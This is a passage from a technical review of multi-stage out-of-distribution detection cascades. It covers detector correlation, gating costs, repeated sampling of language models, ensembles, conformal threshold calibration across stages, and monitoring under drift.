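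However, a low correlation between two scores does not mean that one can correct the other's mistakes. In a third combination the correlation was −0.06, but only because one of the scores was pure noise, with an AUROC of 0.50.

An engineer without OOD examples can at least compare detectors' scores on normal inputs. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) recommends doing this before combining detectors, and drops scores that correlate highly with others on held-out normal images. The correlations differed between two common types of image network, so replacing the classifier means repeating the check. The check is also indirect, because two scores can vary independently on normal images and still both be low for the same OOD image.

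A more direct approach is to search for the OOD images that one detector misjudges most badly and test another detector on them. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) did this with ten strong detectors. Two of them, OE and CSI, are built on different principles, and each detected the images that the other missed most badly. However, detectors with known weaknesses confidently accepted very blurry images with large areas of a single colour.

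These results support using stages that rely on different information. An autoencoder trained separately on the raw images has that advantage over a second score from the classifier, though blank images can still get past both. Using different information matters even more if someone is trying to evade the system. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that an attacker who can imitate normal internal activity can bypass every detector that relies on it.

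### A gate that was cheap but ranked poorly

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WebOverlay*, measured how many targets a first stage misses. Their targets were overlays, such as cookie notices and login boxes that cover a web page, in screenshots from a large web crawl. Their main detector runs a large image network on three full-width crops, from the top, middle and bottom of the page. To reduce computation, they tried putting a smaller detector in front to clear pages without overlays. This is early clearing, though the targets are overlays rather than OOD inputs.

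The test set had 2,364 screenshots, 420 of which had an overlay. Huang and colleagues varied the first stage's threshold and recorded the values in the first two columns below. The third column is calculated from those two.

| Pages passed on | Overlays passed on | Pages without overlays passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% | 99% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% | 87% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% | 72% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% | 59% |
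| 46.7% | 69.0% | 42% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% | 31% |

When the first stage sent 88.6% of pages to the main detector, it kept 95.0% of the overlays, losing 21 to spare the main detector about 270 pages. When it sent 62.6%, it kept only 79.0% of the overlays and lost 88. Choosing the same share of pages at random would have kept 62.6% of the overlays.

The cascade as a whole would probably find fewer, because the main detector found only 86.9% of all overlays when it ran on every page. By the bounds above, the cascade would find between 82% and 87% of overlays if the gate sent 88.6% of pages to the main detector, and between 66% and 79% if it sent 62.6%.

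A gate that clears only 11.4% of pages saves computation only if it uses less than 11.4% of the main detector's computation per page. Huang and colleagues conclude that a cascade is worthwhile only when the gate needs almost no computation and also ranks pages well. This gate had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the main detector. They also tried a weaker gate, with an AUROC of 0.63. Nearly all of its scores were close to 0.5, so every threshold either passed most pages on to the main detector or missed many overlays.

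A simple model shows how much ranking matters. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the gate has to pass on 95% of OOD inputs:

| AUROC of the gate | ID inputs it also has to pass on |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

When OOD inputs are rare, the second column is roughly the share of all traffic that reaches the second stage. That share can be much higher when ID and OOD scores have unequal spreads. The detector with normally distributed scores in the first section has an AUROC of 0.91 but would have to send 61% of ID inputs to the second stage.

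Both gates in the overlay test shrink the whole page to one small square image, which keeps the computation low but probably also explains their poor performance. Some of the pages were 20 times as tall as they were wide, and a button for closing a notice disappears when such a page is shrunk that much. Both gates were also older production models that nobody had tuned for this test, so a purpose-built gate might do better. Huang and colleagues recommend running the main detector on every page where a missed overlay matters, and using the cascade only to limit the load at peak times.

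### Whether the detector that needs more computation sees more

Passing an input to the next stage makes sense only if that stage classifies it more accurately. The evidence is mixed on whether the most computationally demanding detector is also the most reliable, though engineers tend to assume it is.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on two image classifiers: a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned after general pretraining. They used four ID datasets and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups using a separate image network.

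The best detectors depended on the classifier. On the convolutional network, scores based on the geometry of the features did best when the OOD images differed strongly from the training data. On the transformer, the reconstruction error of the features and a gradient-based score were the most consistent. On both, simple scores computed from the class probabilities were best at finding the classifier's mistakes on ID images. So a sequence of stages that works well with one classifier may end with the wrong detector on another.

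Recomputing the scores with Monte Carlo dropout, using 50 runs per image, improved results by a few percent for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but mostly did not help for CIFAR-10, which has ten. A cascade for a ten-class problem could therefore run the model 50 times on its most doubtful inputs and screen them no more accurately than with a single run.

### When a language model always gives the same answer

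Repeated sampling from a language model can fail completely. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. A stricter measure of wording would find fewer such questions, while comparing the answers by meaning put the share at 79%.

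If all the answers to a question fall into one group, the entropy of the group sizes is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. All such questions therefore get the same score, and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers among them is 0.500. Token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word or word fragment as it writes a single answer, still had an AUROC of 0.603 on these questions. It needs almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probability of each next word or fragment. On all 790 questions, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599 and the entropy of the group sizes had 0.548, although the latter took about eleven times the computation.

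Liu attributes the repetition to the training that makes a model follow instructions and match people's preferences. On 200 of the questions, one model's answers all fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions before this training and 28.5% after it. The effect varies a lot between models, and the share was 5.5% and 1.0% for two other tuned models. It also varies with length. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share from 32% to 8%. Anyone who plans to use repeated sampling can check for the problem without labels by sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred questions and counting the groups.

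These AUROCs measure how well the detectors find wrong answers, not OOD inputs, and a model can be wrong about a familiar question. But any detector that compares sampled answers gives its lowest score when all the answers are the same. As the last stage of a cascade, it would therefore accept as in-distribution every OOD input for which the model repeats one answer.

### Liu's cascade and its two figures for savings

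Liu's response is a cascade that starts with token entropy, the signal that takes the least computation. The second stage measures how closely a question resembles its ten nearest neighbours in a collection of questions, and the third measures how closely the people or things named in the question are related. Each stage can flag the answer as uncertain or accept it. If the score falls between the thresholds for these two outcomes, the cascade adds it to a weighted running total, much like a soft cascade, and compares the total with a final threshold after the last stage.

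The signals are only weakly related, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.12. Liu argues that such signals can compensate for each other's failures. In the main test, however, which had two stages and 401 questions, the AUROC was only 0.538 for the cascade and 0.532 with both signals computed for every question, and it fell to 0.486 in cross-validation, no better than guessing. With three stages, adding the other two signals to token entropy raised the AUROC from 0.586 to 0.601.

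Liu reports that the two-stage cascade saves 57% of the computation, but also that it takes 0.716 times as much as running both stages, a saving of 28%. The two figures can describe the same result under different assumptions about the first stage. The cascade stopped at the first stage on 228 of the 401 questions, so it avoided 57% of the second-stage runs. If the first stage takes no computation, that is also the total saving. If both stages take the same amount, running both takes 2 units per question and the cascade takes an average of 1 + 173/401 = 1.43, which is 0.716 times as much. Token entropy takes almost no computation, so 57% is closer to the actual saving, but neither version does well on this task.

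### Ensembles as the stronger evidence

The best support for an expensive last stage comes from deep ensembles. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as OOD images:

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| One network | 31.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four runs | 32.4% |
| BatchEnsemble, four networks that share most of their weights | 29.7% |
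| Deep ensemble, four separately trained networks | 19.9% |

The ensemble missed over a third fewer OOD images than one network, while four runs with dropout made no difference. Zamyatin and colleagues' explanation is that separately trained networks arrive at different solutions, while dropout and shared weights produce small variations on a single one. Consistent with this, the deep ensemble's members disagreed on house numbers more than twice as much as the dropout runs did. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to dropout, because they describe switching it on only after training.

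Xia and Bouganis also found that a second network reliably lowered the miss rate on ImageNet. Adding networks to a larger ensemble helps less. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), doubling one ensemble from five to ten networks raised its detection score by only 0.007 to 0.010 on each of five OOD datasets.

The result does not hold in every test. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested classifiers of brain signals from people imagining movement. A deep ensemble was not significantly better than the top probability or the energy score, and Monte Carlo dropout beat every other method. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a specially designed classifier that needs only one run scored 91.6 on house numbers, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 84.8. The two were about equal on CIFAR-100 images.

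The last comparison doesn't contradict the others, since it is between an ensemble and a different kind of model rather than one of the ensemble's own members. These tests give good reason to expect that adding separately trained copies of an image classifier will reduce misses, but much less reason to expect that a detector is better just because it needs more computation.

### Measuring each stage on what reaches it

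How well a later detector corrects earlier mistakes depends on its detection rate on the OOD inputs that earlier stages let through. Researchers usually measure a detector's miss rate on all OOD inputs, so even a low miss rate doesn't show that it will catch the ones earlier stages missed.

Suppose an early-flagging cascade receives 1,000 OOD inputs. The first stage flags 600, and the second would flag 500 if it ran on all 1,000. If those 500 are all among the 600 already flagged, the second stage catches none of the remaining 400, and the cascade detects 60% of the OOD inputs. If the 500 include all 400 that the first stage missed, the cascade detects 100%. If the stages are independent, the second stage would catch 200 of the 400, for a detection rate of 80%. An engineer therefore can't work out the cascade's detection rate from the two stages' separate rates alone.

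Amigo and colleagues tested their second stage on the clothing pictures that got past the autoencoder, which is the right way to measure whether a later stage corrects earlier mistakes. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) used images altered to mislead a classifier and measured the overlap among three of that classifier's signals: the energy score, the closeness of a decision boundary, and the change in the prediction after flipping or cropping the image. With each signal set to flag 5% of normal images, each caught between 2% and 9% of the altered images that the other two missed. A third stage of this kind would therefore correct only a small share of the remaining misses.

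Measuring the second stage's detection rate takes many OOD examples, because a good first stage leaves few for the second. If the first stage catches 95% of 1,000 OOD inputs, 50 remain, and the margin of error for a second-stage rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points. The examples should also include several kinds of OOD input, with a separate rate for each, because the second stage may catch nearly all the noise images that reach it but miss every fox image, and an average over both would not show this.

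## How thresholds are set at each stage and whether they hold

Designers can use in-distribution data to choose what share of normal inputs a threshold flags, but not what share of OOD inputs it misses. How much this matters depends on the cascade's exit rule.

If an early stage can only flag inputs as OOD and pass the rest on, its only final errors are false flags, and setting its threshold on in-distribution (ID) data can limit how many there are. If it can only clear inputs as normal and pass the rest on, its only final errors are misses. A threshold set on ID data can then control how many normal inputs the stage passes on, but not how many OOD inputs it clears. If the stage can do both, ID data can be used to set the rate of false flags above the upper threshold, but the rate of misses below the lower one remains unknown.

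Careful calibration can't make up for a weak score. *Beyond Validity* (2026) describes conformal anomaly detection as a chain of scoring, calibration and selection, and points out that later steps can't recover evidence lost at an earlier one.

### Dividing a false-flag budget

The recipe for early flagging has three steps:

1. Choose the share of normal inputs that the whole cascade may wrongly flag, such as 1%.
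2. Divide this budget among the stages, so that each has its own share a.
3. At each stage, score n ID inputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, and the stage flags anything above it.

If three independent stages share a total false-alarm rate of 1% equally, each stage's rate a satisfies 1 − (1 − a)³ = 1%, so a is 0.334%. With 1,000 calibration inputs ranked from lowest to highest score, the threshold is at position 1,001 × 0.99666, or 997.7, which rounds up to 998. Only two calibration inputs score above the threshold, so it depends on a few extreme values.

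The rule is conformal, like the p-values described earlier, so it limits the false-flag rate on average over all possible calibration sets. The average here is 3/1,001, or 0.30%. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of the true rate around this average. By its formula, the true rate would be between 0.08% and 0.63% for nine calibration sets out of ten, and above the intended 0.334% for about one in three. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the nine-in-ten range would narrow to 0.24% to 0.43%.

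The Bonferroni split divides 1% by three, giving each stage 0.333%. It doesn't assume independence, because the total can't exceed the sum of the shares however much the stages overlap. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it gives the same position, 998, as the split that assumes independence, so an engineer gains nothing from that assumption. But if the stages mostly flag the same normal inputs, the total may be as low as 0.33%. The cascade then uses only a third of its budget and misses OOD inputs that lower thresholds would have caught.

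An equal split can also detect fewer OOD inputs than an unequal one if one stage detects more of them per false flag than another. The table gives detection rates for two independent stages that share a budget of 1%. ID scores have a mean of 0 at both stages, OOD scores have a mean of 3 at one stage and 1.5 at the other, and all standard deviations are 1.

| Budget for stages 1 and 2 | Stage 1 is better at detecting the OOD inputs | Stage 2 is better |
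|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9% and 0.1% | 75% | 57% |
| 1% and nothing | 75% | 20% |

Giving 0.9% to the better stage gains four percentage points, while giving it to the worse stage loses fourteen. An engineer without OOD examples doesn't know which stage is better, so a roughly equal split is safer.

### Calibrating on the inputs that reach a stage

An engineer can calibrate the second stage on the full set of inputs or only on those that reach it. The choice makes a large difference under early clearing but little under early flagging, because early flagging lets nearly every normal input through to the second stage.

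In the early-clearing example, the first stage passes on 10% of ID inputs, and the second should pass on 20% of those. An engineer might set the second threshold at the score that 20% of all ID inputs exceed. If the two stages' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 51% of the ID inputs that reach the second stage will exceed that threshold, because inputs that score high at the first stage tend to score high at the second. Repeated sampling would then run on 5% of ID inputs instead of 2%, and the average computation per ID input would rise from 1.8 to about 2.7 units.

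The remedy is to run the calibration set through the cascade and set each stage's threshold using only the inputs that reach it. In a simulated supply chain with three stages, Yang and colleagues aimed for 81.8% of cases to pass all three. Calibrating this way gave 82.0%, while setting a separate target for each stage and calibrating on all cases fell 4.7 percentage points short.

Later stages can have too few survivors to set a threshold. Of 1,000 ID inputs in the early-clearing example, 100 reach the second stage and 20 reach the third. A stage needs at least (1 − a)/a survivors, where a is the fraction of them it should flag. That is 9 survivors to flag 10% and 298 to flag 0.334%. With fewer, the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the stage flags nothing.

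Using the same calibration inputs at every stage can break the guarantee. Yang and colleagues give an example with 40 calibration inputs and two stages. Each stage should accept half of what it receives, so the cascade should accept at least 25% of new inputs. The second stage's score is the first stage's score with its sign reversed, and the cascade accepts only 10/41 of new inputs, or 24.4%. The calibration input whose score becomes the first threshold always passes to the second stage, but a new input may not. Leaving that calibration input out of the second calibration and adjusting the second threshold's rank to match raises the share to 11/41, or 26.8%.

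That error is small, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows. A much larger error can arise if the engineer also trains the later detector on the calibration inputs, because the detector may then give them unusually low scores. Suppose a stage should flag 10% of normal inputs, and its calibration set consists of 100 inputs used in training and 100 fresh ones. In the worst case, it would flag 20% of normal inputs. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on regions that earlier stages had passed, so an engineer who copies their method needs separate data to set the thresholds. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, give the same warning about calibrating a classifier's probabilities on its training data.

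Using a fresh batch of inputs for each stage avoids both errors but requires more data. If 1,000 inputs were split into three batches, each threshold in the 1% cascade would be the highest score in its batch. When Yang and colleagues divided 300 cases among ten stages, about two-thirds of the runs had at least one stage with too few surviving cases to set a threshold.

*COINS* (2026) describes a more economical rule for detectors that stay fixed. The engineer decides how many calibration inputs the cascade may exclude in total and divides that number among the stages. For 1,000 inputs and a budget of 1%, the total is ten, which could be split into four, three and three:

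1. Set the first threshold at the fourth-highest score of the first stage, and remove the four inputs at or above it.
2. Rank the other 996 by the second stage's score, set the second threshold at the third-highest, and remove three more.
3. Do the same with the remaining 993 at the third stage.

A new ID input then has a 10/1,001 chance of exceeding at least one threshold, however much the stages overlap. The cascade therefore uses almost all of its budget, without the waste of the Bonferroni split. The true rate would still vary between calibration sets, falling between 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets out of ten.

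Choosing settings by their test results also understates errors, because the best settings partly fit chance features of the test data. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures this effect in three-stage cascades that look for false statements by language models. It compares 36 combinations of pass-on rates, the shares of inputs that stages send on to the next. When the best combination was chosen on one set of data and tested on another, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) fell by at most 0.52 percentage points. The check covered only the rates and thresholds, so choosing the detectors and their order on the test data could understate errors further.

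### Targets for each stage under early clearing

The overall rate at which an early-clearing cascade flags inputs is the product of its stages' rates, so an engineer can find the rate each stage needs by taking a root of the overall rate. If ten stages should together detect 90% of targets, each must pass on 0.9 to the power of 1/10, or about 99%, of the targets it receives. If they should flag only one in a million non-targets, each can pass on 0.000001 to the power of 1/10, or about 25%, of the non-targets it receives.

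In *Relaxed Per-Stage Requirements for Training Cascades of Classifiers*, Sychel, Klęsk and Bera (2020) adjust these targets during training. If the first stage passes on only 15% of the other inputs instead of the permitted 25%, later stages can be more lenient. The next stage can use all the slack and pass on 42%, or the nine remaining stages can share it and pass on 26.6% each. A more lenient stage needs fewer features but sends more inputs to the stages after it, so the average computation doesn't always fall, though it did in their tests with face and letter detectors.

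An engineer with only in-distribution (ID) data can set a threshold for the 25% rate but not for the 99% detection rate. Collected or artificial out-of-distribution (OOD) examples can be used to set the second threshold, but the resulting detection rate applies only to OOD inputs like those examples.

### Tuning all stages together

An engineer can also tune the cascade as a whole instead of giving each stage its own target. Chen used held-out data to choose the threshold of the prompt filter described earlier, minimising the error rate plus an extra penalty for false flags while keeping the average response time within a limit. One prompt in twenty still took almost twice the average time. The method gives no guarantee about errors on new prompts.

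Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, provide such a guarantee for networks with several exits, where an input leaves at the first exit that is confident enough. They limit how much worse the early answers may be than those of the full network. Without labels, they limit how often the two disagree. If k of n calibration inputs get a different answer because they leave early, the confidence threshold is acceptable when

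(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. With 100 inputs and a limit of 5%, at most four may differ. The engineer picks the lowest threshold that meets the condition, since it saves the most computation.

This limits disagreement on average over calibration sets. A stricter version limits it for at least 90% of calibration sets. On ImageNet photographs, with 100 calibration images and an error rate at most five percentage points above the full network's, the average version ran 61% fewer layers and the stricter one 46% fewer. The guarantee assumes that later exits are better on average, which is reasonable within one network but less certain for a cascade of different detectors. It also covers only a single threshold shared by all exits.

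*SAFE-KD* (2026) calibrates each exit separately and makes an overall budget optional. An exit's error rate on all calibration inputs may underestimate its error rate on the harder inputs that earlier exits pass on to it.

Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, limit the expected share of bad decisions among the inputs that a small model keeps for itself. A decision is bad if it fails a standard set by a large model. They rank a batch of new inputs together with validation inputs for which they already know the large model's verdict, then send the least promising new inputs to the large model until the estimated share of bad decisions among the rest is low enough. With m new inputs in the batch and n validation inputs, the estimate is

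m/(n + 1) × (1 + bad validation inputs left)/(new inputs left).

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 new inputs are left, along with 20 bad inputs from a validation set of 500. The estimate is 100/501 × 21/60, or 7%, so the small model could keep all 60 under a 10% limit. In the reported tests, this method met the target, while a plain confidence threshold often missed it.

In an OOD cascade, a bad decision would be clearing an input that the last stage would flag. Both guarantees are weak if OOD inputs are rare. When 1% of inputs are OOD, a cascade that clears everything disagrees with a perfect last stage on only 1% of inputs, so it meets a 5% limit while missing every OOD input. In the early-clearing example, the first stage clears 8,915 inputs, of which five (0.056%) are OOD. To confirm a share that low with Huang and colleagues' formula, an engineer would need about 2,000 validation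 inputs, even if none of them led to a bad decision. It would be more useful to apply the limit only to inputs the last stage would flag, but a sample of 1,000 might contain only ten or twenty of them.

Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, show how guarantees add up over several stages. Their cascade answers multiple-choice questions with a small language model and then, if necessary, a larger one. Each model answers a question 16 times. A conformal threshold, calibrated on questions with known answers, removes the options that the model chose too rarely. If exactly one option is left, the cascade accepts it. If several or none are left, the question goes to the next model. (They regard an empty set as a sign of an OOD question.)

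If each of K models has an error limit of α, the cascade can wrongly accept an answer on up to Kα of all questions, because the models may fail on different questions. Keeping the total within α therefore requires a limit of α/K for each model, which is the Bonferroni split again. With two models and α set to 10%, the worst case is 20%. Measured errors were below this on all eight benchmarks tested but exceeded 10% on two of them. The final set of options omitted the right answer for 13.0% of questions on one medical benchmark, 12.4% on a science benchmark, and at most about 10% on the other six.

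### When the inputs change

All these guarantees require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Thresholds far out in the tail are especially sensitive to drift. If normally distributed ID scores shift upwards by half a standard deviation, a threshold set to flag 5% of ID inputs will flag 12.6%, about 2.5 times as many. A threshold set to flag 0.334% will flag 1.35%, about four times as many, and three such independent stages will together flag 4% instead of 1%. If the scores shift downwards by the same amount, the three stages will together flag only 0.2% of ID inputs, but OOD inputs affected by the same shift would also be easier to miss.

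Small changes in the data over time don't necessarily move the pass rate far from its target. Yang and colleagues also calibrated thresholds on earlier bicycle-rental data and tested them on later data. With two prediction methods, 81.4% and 80.5% of cases passed all stages, compared with a target of 81.8%.

Damaged images have a much larger effect. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, trained a cascade of two image classifiers on clean photographs. The small model's answer stands if its top probability is at least 0.7, and all other images go to the large model. They left this threshold unchanged and tested the cascade on images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity. They found three kinds of failure:

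- **The wrong images go to the large model.** On CIFAR-10 images with the mildest noise, the large model was still right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the small one. But a measure of how well the cascade chooses which images to pass on, where 0 means random and 1 means ideal, fell from 0.69 on clean images to 0.35 under noise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that better choices would have recovered.
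- **The large model fails too.** With the strongest noise on CIFAR-100, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so passing on more images would not have helped.
- **The small model stays confident as images get worse.** In sequences of 30 images with growing damage, the share of CIFAR-10 images passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%.

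The accuracy figures for the first failure are hard to reconcile. The cascade's reported accuracy under noise was between 38% and 58%, lower than either model's at the mildest noise level. A cascade can do worse than both its models only if it tends to pick the wrong one, but a score of 0.35 means it still chose better than at random. The cascade clearly chose less well under noise, but the exact loss in accuracy is uncertain.

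As the images got worse, the cascade needed less computation and its predictions changed less from one image to the next, so an operator who monitored only those two measures would have mistaken the third failure for an improvement. The experiment tested classification, but an early-clearing cascade could fail in the same way if its first stage relies on the classifier's confidence.

Fixed thresholds in early-exit networks can go out of date. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) acknowledges that its method handles OOD data poorly and suggests updating the calibration with fresh data. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) presents a method that keeps adjusting the threshold during use. The method first trains a network to estimate how reliable each exit's confidence is, then tries different thresholds and favours those that best balance estimated risk and speed. It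 needs no labels during use, but its reliability estimates may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Recalibrating without absorbing outliers

Live traffic provides fresh data for setting thresholds, but it is unlabeled and contains OOD inputs. Suppose an engineer regularly resets the threshold so that the cascade flags the top 1% of recent traffic. If a fault makes 5% of inputs OOD, the cascade can flag at most a fifth of them. If a camera fails and sends only broken frames, the cascade will accept most of them as normal once the threshold is reset.

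Leaving flagged inputs out of the new calibration set causes the opposite problem. The set then lacks the most unusual normal inputs, so the new threshold is too low and flags about 2% of normal traffic. The next threshold flags about 3%, and the tenth in the series flags 9.6%, even if the traffic never changes.

Having a person check a random sample is safer. With 1,000 inputs and an OOD rate of 1%, the person would need to find and remove about ten OOD inputs. If these were left in, a threshold set to flag 1% of the batch would flag only about ten inputs, and most of those could be OOD. Resetting a window from unlabelled traffic, as Xia and Bouganis do, is less risky if the final threshold stays fixed, because the reset then changes only which inputs get a second test.

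### What monitoring can reveal

Operators can record each stage's flags, exits and pass-on rate without labels, but the same change can have several causes:

| Change | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A stage flags more inputs | Drift in normal traffic, or more OOD inputs | Look at a random sample of the flagged inputs |
| A stage passes on fewer inputs and computation falls | Easier traffic, or a stage that has become too confident | Run the later stages on a random sample of the inputs that left early |
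| A stage passes on more inputs and computation rises | Drift, more OOD inputs, or an attempt to overload the system | Look at a sample and at where the inputs come from |
| Nothing changes | No problem, or OOD inputs in a blind spot | Insert known OOD inputs and count how many the cascade catches |

An adversary can make any of these problems worse by targeting the weakest stage or by forcing every input to reach the stage that needs the most computation.

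Operators can quickly detect a change in the false-flag rate. If it rises from 1% to 4%, a batch of 1,000 normal inputs will produce about 40 flags instead of 10, far more than chance would explain. Misses do not add flags, so inserting test inputs is the most direct way to check for them, though this measures detection only for the kinds of OOD input the operator thought to include.

When inputs arrive as a continuous stream, an operator can also wait for repeated evidence before raising an alarm. Basora and colleagues do this in a monitor for the electrical system that controls a rocket engine's valves, which they have tested only on simulated data. The monitor uses a running total called CUSUM (cumulative sum). In its basic form, the method adds the amount by which each score exceeds a reference level, subtracts any shortfall, and keeps the total from falling below zero. With a reference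 level of 0.5 and an alarm limit of 2, one score of 0.9 followed by low scores raises no alarm, but five scores of 0.9 in a row do. This reduces false alarms from isolated normal readings but delays the alarm when a real fault begins. The method suits a failing sensor, which keeps producing unusual readings, but it would probably miss a single OOD photograph among thousands of normal ones.
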